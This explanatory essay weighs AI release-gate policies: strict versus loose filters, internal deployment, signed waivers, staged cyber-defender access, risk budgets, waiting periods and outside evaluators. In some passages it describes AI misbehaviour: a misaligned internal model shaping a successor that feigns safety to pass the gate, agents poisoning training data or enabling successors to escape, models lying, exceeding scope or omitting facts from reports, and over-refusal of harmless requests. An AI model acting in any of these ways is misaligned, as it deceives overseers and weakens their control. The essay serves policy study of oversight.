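If the gate allows harmful answers to at most 1% of harmful requests, only the strict filter passes. If 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, the strict filter prevents 35 more harmful answers per million requests than the loose one, but it also refuses about 80,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 2,300 for each additional harmful answer prevented. That may be a good trade for answers about nerve agents, but it is a very bad one for answers about picking locks.

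Refusals can do harm too, for example when the model won't tell a parent which household chemicals are poisonous. The company might add a second safety gate that allows the model to refuse at most 2% of harmless requests. No setting then passes both gates, so the company needs a better filter, which it may not know how to build.

OpenAI could have ended up in the same position with Sol and Astra. If it had required near-perfect results on staying within scope and forbidden any loss of monitorability, Sol would have failed the first gate and Astra the second. A company normally keeps the incumbent model when a candidate fails, but here the incumbent would have failed too.

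### Where a blocked model goes

A company can retrain a blocked model, share it with a few partners or use it in-house. According to Jackson's (2026) Transformer article, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and had not released it to the public four months later.

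On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, weren't yet good enough for more capable models. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the pause had delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

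Amodei announced a separate six-week delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a new model, at the same time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher.

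A week before the announcement, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees at both companies feared their unreleased models were too unsafe to release. More than two dozen sources said that AI's power was outgrowing human control dangerously fast. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart published by METR to compare Anthropic's internal and public models. From late February to late September 2026, the best internal model led the best public one by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index. The index doesn't measure how much more dangerous the stronger model is, but the gap clearly wasn't limited to a brief interval before each launch.

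### How risk moves inside the company

Keeping a model in-house probably reduces misuse. A few thousand employees are much less likely than hundreds of millions of users to include someone planning an attack, and the company knows who its employees are.

A model that misbehaves on its own may be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Customers typically give an agent access to their own files, while employees may give it access to the company's code, its security systems and the training of the next model. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a user making a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch agents that poison training data or leave openings for their successors to escape. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes that even a model nobody is using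 can be stolen.

Patel's argument is strong for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI blocked because of the model's own behavior. It is weaker for Anthropic's pause, since a poor misuse classifier matters less when all the users are employees.

*Beware delaying public deployment* describes how a gate on public release could come too late. In its scenario, a company withholds a misaligned model from the public but uses it internally to automate AI research. The model's goals then shape those of a more capable successor, which may be skilled enough at appearing safe that it passes the gate. The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

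*Beware delaying public deployment* bases its argument on a scenario rather than measurements. It concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term. It also concedes that public release helps other companies speed up their own AI research, which it considers plausibly the biggest drawback of release.

Even if the scenario is wrong, companies have incentives to keep their best models to themselves. Patel expects the leading companies to gain less from selling their current models and more from using them to build the next ones. Public release also takes work on filters, products and legal questions that doesn't help internal research. A strict release gate adds to this work, which a company can avoid by not releasing its best model.

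### A few minimums, with weighing above them

One alternative is to keep hard minimums only for catastrophic or irreversible harms and weigh everything else. If tests are independent and each has a 5% false alarm rate, cutting the number of blocking tests from 40 to 4 lowers the chance of accidentally blocking a sound model from about 87% to about 19%.

People will then argue about which harms belong on the short list. Help with biological weapons obviously does, while an agent that doesn't mention a missing file in its report probably doesn't. But that habit could still do a lot of damage over millions of tasks. Measures left off the list can also get worse together, with gains in capability making up for each small loss. The company could limit this by setting a second, much lower minimum for each of those measures. Sound models would rarely fail it by chance because they would normally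 score far above it.

### Signed waivers

A company can also keep its minimums but allow exceptions, provided that a named person signs each one and the company publishes it. The published record would give the failed test, the score, the reason for the exception, any extra safeguards and the date the exception expires. Under this rule, xAI could still have released its coding model after the model exceeded the limit on lying, but it would have had to call the release an exception.

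*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, proposes a narrow emergency waiver. An auditor could let a developer use one named model early in an emergency, but only to respond to a specific incident. A standards or legislative body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

Waivers fail when signing them becomes routine. The signer knows that refusing will upset colleagues today, while signing will matter only if something goes wrong. Publishing waivers helps because outsiders can see how often a company uses them. If a company needs one waiver in twenty releases, its minimums are probably working, but if it needs fifteen, either the minimums are wrong or nobody is enforcing them. The company may have to withhold some details at first, since an exact account of a weak safeguard would also help attackers.

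### Release in stages

A company can give some users access before others. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues consider a model that is good at both finding and fixing software flaws, and use game theory to work out when early access for defenders is worth the delay.

The developer first chooses a window of W weeks, during which only defenders have the new model. If W = 0, everyone gets it at once, and under an embargo nobody gets it. Defenders and attackers then compete for 48 weeks over up to three flaws. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which about 11% of computers install it each week. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a patch that has shipped. Each side makes one attempt a week, and the chance of success at most steps depends on which model that side has.

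The developer chooses W to maximize

defenders' welfare − c × (weeks withheld from attackers)

where c is the cost of each week's delay. Welfare is negative because it counts the damage from attacks, plus a small cost for each action the defenders take.

If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. Adding these averages gives the expected times for a single flaw. The table leaves out the attacker's route through a shipped patch.

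| Policy | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo: both sides have Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Public release: both sides have Claude Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Early access: only defenders have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Defenders finish before attackers only if they get early access. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview barely changes the defenders' welfare, from −13.79 to −13.22, while attacks become more frequent. Keeping attackers one generation behind raises the defenders' welfare to −9.47. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws and a delay cost of 0.05 a week, the best early-access window is 24 weeks. An embargo gives defenders no head start and incurs the delay cost for all 48 weeks.

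The 24-week window is not a precise estimate, because Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay. They tried a range of values and picked one at which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. The success rates are estimates from a panel of five security experts, all simulated with GPT-5.1. Early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of random draws from the panel's range of estimates, so that result is more reliable than the exact length of the window.

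The model also assumes that attackers can't get the new AI model early and that no rival releases a similar one. If a competitor did so in week 5, the head start would end then. The result may not carry over to biology, because nobody can protect people from a new virus within weeks by shipping a patch. Someone also has to choose the early users. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that access for a few partners misses most of the benefits of a public release, including wider awareness of what AI can do.

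### A risk budget shared across releases

A company can limit its total risk for a year and count each release toward that limit. This addresses the joint-risk problem, in which each release meets the cutoff but their combined risk exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 1% and the company has released two models with estimated risks of 0.4% and 0.3%. A third model with an estimated risk of 0.5% would have to wait, get better safeguards or replace one of the first two. If the company also counts internal use, it can't avoid the limit by keeping a model in-house.

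Unlike an error budget for outages, a budget for catastrophes has to rely on estimates. If the first model's true risk is 4%, the company has taken on four times its 1% limit without knowing it. Teams that want to launch also benefit from low estimates, so someone with no stake in the launch should make the estimates. One company's budget also doesn't limit the risks other companies take. If five companies each use up a 1% budget and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9%.

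### Waiting before internal use

A fixed waiting period can restrict how a company uses a model internally, which a gate on public release does not. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The commitment doesn't cover other internal work. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

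Two forecasts suggest that waiting periods would delay AI progress only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new model in turn, but it is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if adopted throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Both forecasts use models from the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement isn't strong confirmation.

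Häggström, a critic of Anthropic's plan, calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of human control, a 14-day wait for each adds up to 84 days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate.

The 14-day wait is also short for testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods under the EU's Code of Practice. Fourteen calendar days include only ten business days. A waiting period alone is also not a gate, because the model doesn't have to pass anything. A company could discover a serious fault on day 3 and still start using the model on day 15.

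The details of the rule affect how many models the testers see. Under annawang's plan, a developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, with an auditor. The developer may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing during a waiting period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Training continues in the meantime.

If the 14-day wait before using a checkpoint also stopped training of the next one, a developer that filed five checkpoints would lose 70 days, while one that filed only the last would lose 14. Developers would therefore file fewer checkpoints, and testers would find problems later. If training can continue during the wait, a developer can file a checkpoint every week and start using each one two weeks later, so filing more of them adds no delay.

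The plan still leaves room for argument about which models it covers. It applies to a family of models once one checkpoint in the family is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait, and the developer is the first to judge whether that has happened. A developer that judges wrongly faces a penalty, but annawang doesn't specify its size. Google's upgraded Deep Think shows how a company and its critics can disagree about whether a model is new.

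Patel would add a condition to the waiting period that no model could help build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. This would close most of the gap between internal and public models and give thousands of outsiders a chance to find faults. But a company whose model failed the release gate would lose a research tool as well as sales, so it would have even more reason to weaken the gate. The public version might also differ from the internal one. Patel thinks it could be sensible for public models to refuse frontier AI research, in which case 90 days of public use would reveal little about how a model behaves when it does that research internally.

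### A decision by an outside body

Every option so far leaves at least part of the decision to the company. Jackson welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to decide. A company has strong financial reasons to offer the best model on the market, and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. Companies that are behind have even more reason to ignore safety concerns. Jackson also criticizes OpenAI's record, including its repeated failures to secure models internally. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

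The best objection to letting an outside body decide is that it could have better motives than the developer and still make worse decisions. It would know less about the model. People blame officials for disasters but seldom for benefits that never arrived, so officials would tend to block too much. Lifland thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). If a government controls only public release, the company can still use a blocked model internally.

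These are real problems, but poor science also makes a company's judgment unreliable, and the company has money at stake. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models because he considers it better than trusting companies to weigh their own risks and benefits. Amodei also supports this power. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei wants it to cover internal training and use as well as public release, and to follow a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.

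An outside body would learn more if it could work inside the company, and evaluators gained much better access in late 2026. Between August and October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed internal performance data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

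In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider working only from published documents would have struggled to reach that conclusion.

Readers can't fully check METR's work. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

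Johnson reports that Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law that would make embedded evaluators part of the oversight of frontier AI. For now, the evaluators at Anthropic can examine a model and criticize a decision to use it, but Anthropic still makes the decision.
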